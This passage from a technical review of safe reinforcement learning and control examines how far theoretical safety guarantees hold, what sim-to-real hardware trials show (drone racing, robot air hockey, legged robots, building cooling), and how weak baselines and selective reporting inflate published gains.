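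Even the larger margin fails if the standard deviation is wrong. A common shortcut replaces the plant's curved response with a straight line through the average prediction. Suppose the next state is x², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The straight line is flat there, so the controller predicts exactly 0 with no uncertainty. The next state actually averages 0.25 and exceeds 0.96 one time in twenty.

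Schoellig and colleagues note that some methods also ignore correlations between successive predictions. Suppose the model's error has a standard deviation of 1 cm per step and the errors add up over ten steps. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 3.2 cm, and a margin of 5.2 cm prevents a violation with 95% probability. But a model that is wrong in one state is usually wrong in the same direction nearby. If the error is the same at every step, the total has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the chance of a violation with the same margin is 30% instead of 5%.

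The literature discusses these problems fairly openly. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) warns that methods which disregard unlikely model errors can't guarantee the chosen probability at all times, because their assumption holds only one step ahead. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) penalizes the controller for breaking some of its chance constraints instead of requiring it to satisfy them, and acknowledges that this gives up the guarantee. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) presents its path-following examples only as empirical demonstrations, and the same description would fit the examples in many other papers.

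According to *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024), existing approximations either fail to ensure that the running system meets its constraints or are too cautious to be useful.

### Learned certificates

A safety filter needs some way to tell which actions are safe. One option is a barrier function b, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In a simple version, the filter allows an action only if

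b(next state) ≥ (1 − a) b(present state),

where a is between 0 and 1. If a = 0.2 and b is now 1, it must be at least 0.8 at the next step. It can shrink towards zero but never become negative, so the plant stays in the safe set. The proof requires that every safe state has at least one available action that meets the condition.

A car's distance from a wall, for example, seems a sensible choice for b but fails this requirement. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so when it is 10 m from the wall, b is 10 but no action can prevent a crash. A neural network trained to separate crashed cars from intact ones could easily learn this false barrier. A network can also be slightly wrong near the boundary and approve an action that leads just outside the safe set.

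Random tests are a poor way to find such errors. If the faulty region takes up a millionth of the state space, a million random tests will miss it 37% of the time. A policy trained with the filter in place may still reach that region, especially if it can earn more reward there.

Schoellig and colleagues list software that fits a neural barrier function to labelled data, and note that users must verify the result separately. Another tool, FOSSIL, formally verifies the neural barrier functions it produces. Researchers can also compute the safe set on a grid of states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, a cart-pole needs 100 million points and a quadrotor with 12 variables needs 10²⁴.

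Yin and colleagues compared their learned filter with an ordinary neural network trained for the same job. At the highest level of disturbance on the double integrator, their simplest plant, 81% of steps were unsafe without a filter, 18% with the ordinary network and none with their filter. Their filter can be checked formally because it solves a small optimisation problem at each step. The check solves a second optimisation problem to find the safe state and proposed action that would take the filtered plant closest to the edge of the safe set, or furthest beyond it. If the plant stays inside the set in this worst case, it will also stay inside at every later step.

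The filter learns without the plant's equations, but the check needs them and requires them to be linear. The simulated cart-pole is nonlinear. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem completely, whereas Yin and colleagues found that about ten iterations were enough for good performance. They report violation rates but not whether any of their filters passed the check. "Verifiable" in their title therefore means that the filter's structure allows verification, and the evidence for the trained filters still comes from simulations.

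### What "provable" covers in two recent papers

In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) train a policy on recorded data, so training can't cause new accidents. The policy takes two targets, one for reward and one for cost. Its actual cost often differs from the target, so the method tries different targets on the system being controlled and uses a Gaussian process to estimate which untried targets are safe.

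The proof guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the average cost stays within the limit for every pair of targets tried. It assumes a first pair known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L that limits how quickly the cost can change between pairs. If the cost limit is 20, the upper estimate of the cost for one pair is 15 and L is 2, the method can approve other pairs within a distance of 2.5 of that pair.

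In the experiments, Wachi and colleagues set L to 0, which would be correct only if every pair had the same cost. With L at 0, the rule as written would approve all pairs as soon as it had approved one. The program presumably relies on the Gaussian process's upper estimate for each pair instead, which can also be justified mathematically, but only if the Gaussian process describes the cost correctly. The experiments used the same smoothness setting for the cost on all nine tasks.

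The final policies had an average cost within the limit on all nine simulated tasks, while each of the six rival methods exceeded it on at least one. However, a few of the target pairs tried along the way were unsafe. Wachi and colleagues explain that the guarantee is only probabilistic and that an accurate Gaussian process is not always feasible. If the guarantee holds with 95% probability, the first explanation can account for unsafe pairs in at most one run in twenty. If they occur in clearly more runs than that, one of the theorem's assumptions must be false.

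Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate their theorem from their experiments more clearly. Their algorithm draws M possible versions of the plant from a Gaussian process and looks for a policy that is safe in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one version is probably close to the real plant. The proof requires

M ≥ ln q / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

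where q is the allowed probability of failure, n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the plant can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With q = 0.05, n = 4, B = 2 and φ = 1, M must be about 490,000.

| | Theorem | Simulated pendulum and cart-pole | Physical race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gaussian process | Gaussian process | Neural networks |
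| Versions of the plant | As many as the formula requires | 30 | 5 |
| How they are drawn | Once, as complete functions | Afresh at every time step | One per network |
| Safety limit | Strict for every version | Fixed penalty | Adjustable penalty |

Vignola and colleagues say that the theory does not cover their main way of drawing the simulated versions and that the theorems do not apply to the neural-network version. They observed no violations in the main simulations, which used five seeds. This is evidence that 30 simulated versions were enough for those two plants, but it does not guarantee that 30 would be enough for a third. The theorem also limits only the average cost.

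### The experiment that suits a theorem

When a program correctly implements the method that was proved safe, the most useful experiment is to check the theorem's assumptions on the plant the controller will run. For tube-based MPC, researchers can subtract the predicted state from the measured one at every step and compare the difference with the assumed bound. A drone with 50 control steps per second provides 30,000 such measurements in ten minutes, far more than the complete episodes it could fly in that time.

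If all 30,000 measurements are within the bound and independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of larger disturbances is 0.01% per step. At that rate, the chance that the bound fails at least once in 1,000 steps is almost 10%. The bound should therefore be well above the largest disturbance measured. Gusts last for many steps, so the measurements are not really independent. The test flights also need to include the strongest wind and heaviest load the drone will face.

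For a controller that predicts the plant's state with a Gaussian process, researchers can count how often the actual state falls inside the predicted 95% region. They should test predictions as far ahead as the controller plans, because small one-step errors can add up. For a barrier function, they can first verify the function on a model and then measure the model's errors on the plant.

None of these checks can restore a guarantee that no longer applies to the program. CPO's theorem would not cover the method's estimated costs or recovery steps even on a plant that satisfied every assumption.

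## What happens when safety claims are tested on hardware

In a typical simulator, a drone's measurements are exact, its motors respond as modelled, and the simulation pauses while the policy computes its next command. None of this is true of a physical drone. Researchers call the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the physical system the sim-to-real gap.

Part of the gap between simulation and hardware comes from delay. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that took about 40 milliseconds to gather an observation, compute an action and carry it out. The robots required a new command every 20 milliseconds, so each movement responded to a situation about two commands old. A drone flying at 2 metres per second covers 8 cm in 40 milliseconds, which is enough to hit an obstacle it would have missed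 in simulation.

Sensors add noise, and motors have limits that a simple simulator may leave out. Contact is hard to simulate because forces change abruptly when two objects touch. Machines also wear out. Batteries drain and propellers chip, so a drone changes slightly between the first trial and the last.

Competitions provide the best evidence of how much these issues matter, because their organisers run the hardware tests and have no method of their own to promote.

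### A drone race with simulated and real rounds

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest held at a 2022 robotics conference. Entrants wrote controllers for a palm-sized quadrotor that had to fly through a series of gates, avoid obstacles and stop at a target. They developed the controllers in a simulator based on the safe-control-gym suite by Yuan and colleagues, and the organisers then flew the best entries on a real drone in Toronto.

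The safety rule was much stricter than a limit on average cost. An episode counted as a success only if the drone had no collisions and broke no other constraint, such as the boundary of the flight area. Among successful entries, the faster ones ranked higher.

The competition had four simulated levels and one with a real drone. At level 0, the controller had complete information about the drone and the course. Level 1 randomized the drone's mass and inertia, and level 2 also moved the gates and obstacles. Level 3 changed all of these again before every episode. The table gives the three finalists' ranks for safety and speed.

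| Team | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 2 and 3 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| H² | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| USTC | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ekuflie | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The team that did best on the hardest simulated levels came last of the three teams on the real drone. H², which did best on the real drone, had not won any simulated level. It won the competition overall only because the organisers also awarded points for using little data and computing time. Four of the five levels were simulated, so on safety and speed alone H² would have finished behind both other teams.

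Ekuflie's fall can be traced fairly clearly to the team's controller, which used a form of MPC that needed a lot of computing time. The simulator waited for each command, but the real drone did not. Flights took 10 to 11.5 seconds in the team's own simulations of level 3, but about 21 seconds in the organisers' final comparison, because the controller fell back on a slower, more cautious mode. Dao and colleagues found the same weakness in MPC when they added computing delays to a simulation. Teetaert and colleagues plan to enforce strict time limits in future simulated rounds.

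USTC's flights also took longer on the real drone, at 15.9 seconds compared with about 12 seconds on the harder simulated levels. The team had trained a small neural network to estimate errors in the drone's mass during flight, but the finalists otherwise relied on conventional planning and control. None of them used reinforcement learning to fly the drone, so the contest is better evidence about simulators than about safe RL.

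The loss in speed is well documented, but the effect on safety is less clear. The organisers compared ten simulated and ten real flights for each finalist and concluded that safety in particular had transferred well, since the drones followed similar paths in both. They do not give a rate of violations for the real flights, and ten flights are too few to measure a low one. When Ekuflie ran 100 simulations of level 3, the drone collided in 2% and broke a constraint in 4%. If real flights failed at the combined rate of 6%, there would be a 54% chance of seeing no failures in ten flights.

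The contest also shows that a simulator can be accurate for some controllers and much less so for others. Before the competition, the organisers flew seven test controllers 30 times each, and the real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average. Among the finalists, even Ekuflie's flights, which had the smallest error, were off by about 20 cm in each horizontal direction. Entrants optimise their controllers for speed, which can push the drone into manoeuvres that nobody has checked the simulator on. Ekuflie's flights were also the slowest, so a small sim-to-real gap does not guarantee good performance.

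### Robot air hockey

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge of 2023 used two industrial robot arms, each holding a mallet at one end of a table. In the qualifying stage, the robot had three tasks: score a goal against a moving opponent (Hit), stop an incoming puck (Defend), and move a puck from the edge of the table to a good shooting position (Prepare). The best teams then played full 15-minute matches.

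Entrants had access to an idealised simulator, but the organisers tested their policies in a second one with deliberate errors. The robot arm did not quite match its model, the measurements were noisy, air currents disturbed the puck, and the tracking system sometimes failed to detect the puck. Entrants could try their policies in this second simulator only once a day, a limit meant to imitate researchers' limited access to a real robot.

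Policies received penalty points for safety violations. An episode added three points if the mallet left the permitted area or height, two if a joint went past its position limit, one if a joint moved too fast, and between half a point and two points if the policy computed too slowly. A policy with at most 500 points in 1,000 episodes of a task counted as "deployable", meaning safe enough for the real robot.

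This limit is generous, since a policy could move the mallet outside its permitted area in 166 of 1,000 episodes, or about one in six, and still qualify. The organisers could accept this because they had fitted the real arms with a spring-loaded rod and a foam-filled mallet to limit the damage from mistakes. The same score would be alarming on a robot without such protection.

The table shows some of the qualifying results. The last column gives the penalty points on each team's worst task.

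| Team | Main method | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | MPC with some learned parts | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | RL (PPO) | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 341 |
| SpaceR | RL with a learned model | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 221 |
| Organisers' baseline | Safe RL | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 33 |
| RL3_polimi | RL and learned rules | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 920 |

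RL3_polimi had the third-best overall score for performance but too many penalty points to count as deployable. Its penalties depended heavily on the task, with 1.5 points on Defend and 920 on Hit. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to situations that did not occur in training. They found that policies trained with penalties for unsafe actions can work well in familiar situations but fail badly in new ones. Teams that used more conventional engineering, such as calculating the joint angles for a desired mallet position, kept to the constraints better. One entry had no penalty points but never scored in the Hit task.

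The organisers also tested the policies with each of the four simulator errors separately. An inaccurate model of the arm made little difference, because a feedback controller corrected the arm's movements. Measurement noise also made little difference, because most teams filtered it out. Losing track of the puck and disturbing its path did much more harm, especially in the Hit task, where a small error in the angle of a fast shot is enough to miss the goal.

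Measuring the effect of each error separately is useful for anyone deciding which parts of a simulator to improve, and nobody could do it on a real table, where the errors all occur together. But the results show how each error affects success rates, not penalty points. An error that hardly affects the number of goals could still make the arm hit the table more often.

### What the real arms required

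The organisers then put the top three teams' policies on the real robots. Every team did considerably worse than in simulation, even though the test simulator was deliberately inaccurate. The policies also needed manual tuning and an extra safety layer, which checked each command before the arm carried it out. The layer corrected the height of the mallet, rejected movements that the arm could not make, and returned the arm to its starting position if the mallet flipped over.

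With these changes, the robots completed two full games. The organisers did not count this stage towards the result because they had helped so much. The games also provide little evidence about the policies' safety, because the safety layer prevented many of the violations they might have caused. The same problem arises whenever researchers add a safety filter only for the hardware trial, because a trial without violations is then evidence for the policy and filter together.

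Liu and colleagues write that their tests in the inaccurate simulator closely predict results on the real robot, but the evidence for this is thin. The MPC-based entry did best in both settings, which supports the claim. However, they report no success rates or penalty points for the real arms, and three teams playing two games is too small a sample to establish much. They also found that every team did considerably worse on the real arms, which suggests that the simulator was more useful for identifying the best team than for predicting how well it would play.

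### Adding simulator errors to the constraint

Most authors who test on hardware evaluate their own method. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also reports trials of a rival method on the same robots, which makes its trials more informative than most.

The comparison method was domain randomization, the usual way to prepare a policy for hardware. In this version, the policy only has to keep its average cost across the simulated variants of the robot within the limit, so it can meet that requirement and still exceed the limit on the real robot. Suppose the policy's cost per episode is 10 in nine variants and 100 in the tenth. The average is 19, which is below a limit of 25, but if the real robot resembles the tenth variant, its cost will be about four times the limit.

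*SPiDR* starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · W.

Here W is the average distance between the simulated and the real next state, L limits how steeply the expected future cost changes from one state to the next, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so if L is 2 and the simulator's prediction is off by 0.01 at each step, the real cost can exceed the simulated one by about 2.

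Nobody knows W without data from the real machine, so As and colleagues estimate it from the disagreement between the simulated variants. At each training step, they ask several variants to predict the next state, calculate the variance v of the predictions, and train the policy on a higher cost:

new cost = cost + λv.

If four variants predict that a robot will tilt by 9, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the variance is 0.5, and with λ = 0.02 the step gets an extra penalty of 0.01. If they predict 4, 10, 10 and 16 degrees on a sharper turn, the variance is 18 and the extra penalty is 0.36. The policy therefore learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends on details the simulator may have wrong.

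This estimate is weak because the variants can agree and all be wrong. If none of them includes motor delay, for example, delay adds nothing to the variance. The proof of safety deals with this by assuming that the mismatch is bounded and that λ is large enough. The hardware trials are important because nobody can confirm those assumptions from the simulator alone.

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, then ran five real trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot. Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both. The researchers got the same result on the four-legged robot when they replaced the underlying RL algorithm with PPO.

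SPiDR's extra caution did not reduce its reward much. On the four-legged robot, SPiDR and plain domain randomization lost similar amounts of reward when they moved to hardware. On the car, SPiDR earned more because the policies trained with plain domain randomization drove too fast and overshot the target.

This is good evidence that a policy can satisfy a constraint across a range of simulated variants and still break it on the real machine. It is weaker evidence that SPiDR's penalty is needed. The main comparison gave SPiDR and domain randomization the same cost limit. Training domain randomization with a stricter limit would leave a margin, much as Spoor and colleagues suggest for differences between training runs, and would be simpler than SPiDR if it worked as well.

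A third method, RAMU, completed only 12% of its trials on the four-legged robot and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of them. RAMU is a relevant comparison because it was designed for inaccurate simulators, but it ran with its default settings, and tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### Forty collisions in 500 trials

He, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger hardware test in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal among eight cylindrical obstacles. Their method limits the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, rather than the average cost of all episodes.

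The policy was trained in simulation, then tested in 500 trials on a physical robot of a different make, in a laboratory with the same layout.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| "Overall safety" | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The collision rate rose almost fivefold, to about 40 crashes in 500 trials, while the "overall safety" score hardly changed. He et al. conclude that the policy kept its safety margins in the real world.

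The two results are compatible because the safety score is the share of moments along the robot's path at which the policy passed a check, not a count of trials. For each moment, a program calculates every action the policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. It then simulates nine of these actions, including the most extreme, to see whether any would cause a collision before the next command.

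A robot on its way to a crash passes this check most of the time, because it is only in danger near the end. In the real trials that ended in a collision, 91.0% of moments counted as safe, compared with 99.9% in successful trials. Weighting these figures by the number of trials gives the reported overall score of 99.2%. By the same calculation, a robot that crashed in half of its trials would score about 95%.

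The check also leaves out some of what changes on hardware. It allows for small errors in the sensor readings, but it uses a simple model of the robot's motion and covers only the next command. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and delays in the robot's movements. A delayed action can cause a crash even if it passed the check. They acknowledge that the check does not prove that the whole system is safe.

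The collision rate is therefore the better measure of safety here, and the 500 trials give a fairly precise estimate of it. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval is about 6% to 11%. The simulated rate is less certain because it comes from five training runs tested on only ten pairs of starting points and goals, so the true increase could be more or less than fivefold.

In simulation, the method had the lowest collision rate of seven methods, and the next best, RCPO, crashed in 4.0% of episodes. But He and colleagues report real collision rates only for their own method, so the study does not show whether it is safer than its rivals on a real robot. RCPO could have had the lower collision rate there if its performance had dropped less in the transfer from simulation.

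### A rival that changed on the way to the building

Robotics policies usually get worse on hardware, but a learned controller's advantage seemed to grow when it was tested in an office near Zurich. In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) trained an RL agent to cool a room with cold water running through the ceiling. Every five minutes, the agent chose how far to open a valve. It had to save energy while keeping the temperature between 22 and 24 °C during working hours.

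In simulation, the strongest of several baselines was model predictive control (MPC), which kept the temperature about as well as the agent but used 29% less energy. (The abstract instead reports that the agent used 29% more energy than MPC, but if MPC used 29% less, the agent used 41% more.) No engineer could build this MPC controller, because it used a perfect model of the room and the actual future weather.

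Silvestri and colleagues compared the agent with MPC only in simulation. In the real building, they compared it with the best of three rule-based controllers, which opened or closed the valve when the temperature crossed a threshold. The headline result was a 68% improvement in temperature control. That controller is much easier to beat than MPC, so the two results in the abstract don't show that the agent caught up with MPC in the building. A realistic MPC, with an imperfect model and ordinary weather forecasts, would have been a fairer baseline in both settings.

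Rule-based baselines are common in such trials. Silvestri and colleagues describe three earlier field studies of RL for heating, all of which used a rule-based baseline. This comparison makes sense if the aim is to show that a new controller improves on the building's existing one, but it does not show that learning was the best way to achieve that improvement.

The 68% is also uncertain because the controllers ran at different times. The rule-based controller ran for six days in late June. One version of the agent ran for 19 days in July, and a second ran from late July to late August, after the building's operators had lowered the water temperature, which raised the cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts. The researchers left out days when the connection to the building failed for more than two and a half hours, and a period when the ventilation was off.

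To correct for the weather, they multiplied each day's violations by

(average outdoor temperature / that day's temperature) × (average sunshine / that day's sunshine).

Suppose the average is 24 °C and 200 watts of sunshine per square metre, and one day has 30 °C and 250 watts. The ratio of the average to that day's value is 0.8 for both, so 5 degrees of violations are multiplied by 0.8 twice and count as 3.2. It is right to reduce the figure for a hot, sunny day, but violations do not grow in proportion to temperature and sunshine. A mild day may have none, and a slightly warmer day can push the room over the limit. One controller ran for six days in June and the other for several weeks in high summer, so the result depends a lot on this formula.

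The first version of the agent reduced violations by 69% and cooling by 9%. The second reduced violations by 68% but used more cooling, so the abstract's statement that the improvement came without extra energy fits the first version better than the second. In simulation, the agent had reduced violations by only 20–26% compared with the rule-based controllers. The reduction on hardware may have been larger because the simulator left out disturbances that the agent handled well, such as an occupant opening a door to a cooler room. The choice of days could also explain part of the difference. Switching between the controllers every day or two throughout the summer would have separated the two explanations with little extra effort.

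### What hardware trials can and cannot replace

These studies support both sides of the old argument about whether to trust simulation. The case for distrust is that plain domain randomization and the navigation policy both failed in ways that did not show up in the training simulator.

Hardware trials, however, have weaknesses that simulations avoid. They are usually small. The air hockey organisers ran 1,000 simulated episodes per task for each entry, which would take 2.8 hours on a real robot if nothing went wrong. Testing all 13 entries and baselines on three tasks would take over 100 hours, not counting repairs and resetting the puck. Researchers also can't repeat a real trial under exactly the same conditions, and they have good reason not to test dangerous cases, such as a drone's motor failing above a crowd, which they can simulate repeatedly.

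Authors also choose which policies to test on hardware. They can leave out a competing method that needs too much work, or a policy of their own that looks risky, and they may never report a failed transfer. A trial like that of As and colleagues, which also ran the competing method on the real machines, is therefore much more valuable than a video of one successful policy.

Only hardware can test some claims. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a method for learning safely on the machine itself. It starts with a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator, and lets a more ambitious policy act as long as

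cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come < d.

Suppose the cost limit d is 25, the robot has already incurred a cost of 10, and the estimate for the rest of the episode is 12. The total is 22, so the ambitious policy may continue. If its next action would raise the estimate to 16, the total would be 26, so the cautious policy takes over. The estimate assumes that the cautious policy controls the robot from then on, so the safety guarantee depends on that policy being safe on the real machine. If the policy came from a simulator, it has to transfer successfully before learning starts. Wendl and colleagues report hardware experiments in support of their theory. Such experiments are an essential part of the evidence for this kind of method, because simulation can't show whether the cautious policy remains safe on the real machine.

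### Whether simulated rankings predict real ones

Hardware trials would matter less if the safest method in simulation were reliably the safest in reality. Researchers can check this by running several methods in both settings and comparing the two rankings. A common measure is the rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

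Among the three finalists in the drone race, one team moved by two places between the simulated and real rankings and the others moved by one, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is −0.5. The result is the same for the easy and hard simulated levels. This negative correlation is weak evidence against the simulation, because with three teams a random order gives −0.5 or lower half of the time. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Reducing that probability below 5% takes at least four methods, and in practice many more are needed because few matches are perfect.

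None of the hardware trials described here tested enough methods for this. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, lists gathering evidence that safety carries over from simulation to reality as a direction for future research.

Even a high correlation would not show that a policy meets a safety limit. Suppose three policies collide in 1%, 2% and 4% of simulated episodes and in 5%, 10% and 20% of real ones. The ranking is the same, so ρ is 1, and a researcher could use the simulator to choose the best policy. But if the highest acceptable collision rate is 3%, the first two policies would pass in simulation even though both are unsafe in reality. A simulator that ranks policies correctly is therefore enough to support a claim that one method is safer than another, but a claim that a policy meets a limit requires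 accurate collision rates.

Researchers can also check a method without hardware by training in one simulator and testing in another, as the air hockey organisers did. The results of As and colleagues suggest that this works better when the second simulator models effects that the first lacks than when only the settings change. RAMU and SPiDR did about equally well on a standard set of tasks with altered physical parameters. SPiDR did much better on a simulated race car, where the test simulator included effects missing from the training simulator. It also did much better on the four-legged robot. Plain domain randomization broke its limit in all six simulated tests and on both machines, so in this case the simulated tests correctly predicted failure on hardware. The comparison with RAMU is less certain because RAMU was run with its default settings.

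### Sharing the hardware

Most laboratories lack the resources to run ten rival methods on a robot, but they could send their programs to one that already has the robot set up, as teams did in the drone race. The organisers connected the drone's own control software to the simulator, so entrants could move their code to the real drone without changing it. Everyone flew the same type of drone on the same course, and teams from Singapore, Argentina and China competed without travelling to Toronto.

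Having organisers run the test removes several problems with authors' own trials. Authors can't leave out a rival method or quietly drop a policy that crashes. The organisers can also keep the test course secret so that nobody tunes a controller to it.

The rules of a shared test bed still affect which methods do well. In the drone race, every entry had to send its commands through a standard onboard controller, and the scoring penalised time spent on learning. Some entrants said afterwards that this left little reason to use RL. In a survey after the event, participants rated the contest 4.5 out of 5 for relevance to robotics but 3.1 for relevance to learning. The participants were mostly students, and the rest worked in industry, so the results may not reflect what specialists in each method could achieve. Both competitions used camera systems that tracked the objects precisely, so entrants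 did not have to perceive them with sensors on the robot.

Complicated hardware is harder to share. Liu and colleagues explain that their air hockey robots need an engineer to supervise them and can't support many teams learning on them at once. They say TOTO, another robot benchmark, has deployed learned policies more extensively, but their own fast-moving task depends on many systems that can fail. They may include the real robots in scoring a future competition.

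A shared test bed would be most useful for safety research if its operators published the simulated and real results of every entry, including the number of violations in each trial. After a few competitions, there would be enough data to calculate a meaningful rank correlation between the simulated and real results. The operators could also run a standard controller between entries to detect hardware changes, such as a worn propeller or a weak battery, that might otherwise be mistaken for differences between methods.

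## How far published gains shrink when others check them

Independent researchers have rechecked only a few published safety claims. Ray and colleagues found that CPO stayed within its limits much less well than its inventors had reported, and Kunapuli and colleagues found that RL's lead over classical quadrotor control mostly disappeared when both methods were treated equally. Nobody knows how well the rest of the published results would hold up, but audits of whole bodies of work in other fields offer some guidance.

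### Seventy-six claims of a faster solver

The most useful audit comes from physics simulation. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change over space and time. Computers usually solve them approximately, by dividing space into a grid and stepping forward in time. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster, and compared them with a standard solver as the baseline.

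McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They read the titles of everything published since 2016 by a list of authors they knew in the field, then went through every article that cited either of two key papers. They added the co-authors of each matching article to the list, which grew to 258 names. By April 2023 they had 358 candidate articles, of which 82 met their criteria. Of those, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

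They checked the main result of each of the 76 against two rules. One requires researchers to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often train a network on the output of a very accurate solver and then time the network against that same solver, even though the network is less accurate. Suppose the solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, with an error of 0.1%, and one second on a coarse grid, with an error of 3%. A network that takes two seconds and has an error of 3% seems 50 times as fast as the solver, but on the coarse grid the solver is twice as fast as the network. (By the same faulty comparison, the solver is 100 times as fast as itself.)

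The other rule requires comparison with an efficient standard method for the equation being solved. One article broke it by using a program for two-dimensional problems on a one-dimensional problem. Three others compared their networks with strong baselines in the main text but reported results against weaker ones in the abstract.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 followed both, and two were doubtful. According to the table of individual verdicts, 41 articles broke the equal-accuracy rule and 25 broke the efficient-method rule, including six that broke both. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. Other experts might disagree about which methods count as efficient, but 35 articles, almost half the total, broke only the equal-accuracy rule, which requires much less judgement to apply.

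The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so a spectacular speed-up was itself a reason to suspect a weak baseline.

### The same results against stronger baselines

A new method that was compared with a weak baseline may still beat a stronger one, so McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The table gives six of them.

| Problem | Published result | Result with a stronger baseline |
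|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Advection (a quantity carried along by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid | 4–8 times fewer unknowns to solve for | 2–4 times fewer |
| Burgers' equation | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
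| Poisson's equation, used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The standard method outperformed the network in seven of the ten cases. In the other three, the network kept an advantage, but a much smaller one. In nine cases, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the article's.

McGreivy and Hakim chose these ten articles from the 60 with weak baselines, mostly picking highly cited ones on simple problems. Because the sample was not random, it does not show that 70% of results in the whole literature would reverse.

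They also looked for signs that negative results go unreported. In a random sample of articles from the field, 232 abstracts mentioned an experimental result. Of these, 220 (95%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. The numbers might be similar in a field whose methods really worked, so this is weak evidence by itself.

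A second comparison is more convincing. Physics-informed neural networks are a popular type of solver, but specialists know they are slower than standard methods on problems of this kind. In McGreivy and Hakim's random sample of 60 articles that used them, only five (8%) gave the speed relative to a standard solver in the abstract, and only seven gave it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed their method was faster, 61 (80%) gave the relative speed in the abstract. Researchers seem to report speed when it favours their method and omit it otherwise.

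McGreivy and Hakim estimate what the record would look like with strong baselines and full reporting, though they say that the estimate illustrates a trend and isn't precise. A rough calculation of the same kind starts with the results reported in the two groups of articles, which are 76 wins for machine learning and at most seven losses, a success rate of about 92%. If all 60 articles in the second group had reported their speed, the rate would be 76 out of 136, or 56%. If 70% of the wins over weak baselines also turned into losses, only 34 wins would remain, or 25%. The last figure depends on an arbitrary sample size and on ten hand-picked repeats, but both corrections lower the rate substantially.

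### Older cases

Researchers had already found similar problems in other fields, including recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 recommenders based on neural networks and succeeded with seven. After tuning, simple older methods, such as suggesting what similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites the study as evidence that the field had made less progress than it reported.

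In metric learning, a network learns to judge how similar two images are. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) trained old and new methods under the same conditions, they found only a marginal improvement.

### Selective publication

Even with fair baselines, the published record would be too optimistic if researchers were more likely to publish good results than bad ones. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, imagine ten teams that independently have the same idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and drop it. The ninth gets a good result by chance, and the tenth keeps adjusting the method until it outperforms the alternatives on the team's own data. Only these last two teams publish, so readers see no evidence against the idea.

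A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a new safe RL method and an old one both average 20 violations per episode, and the difference measured in one experiment has a standard error of 3. Teams publish only if the new method seems to have at least 3 fewer violations. The average published reduction is then

σ · φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)),

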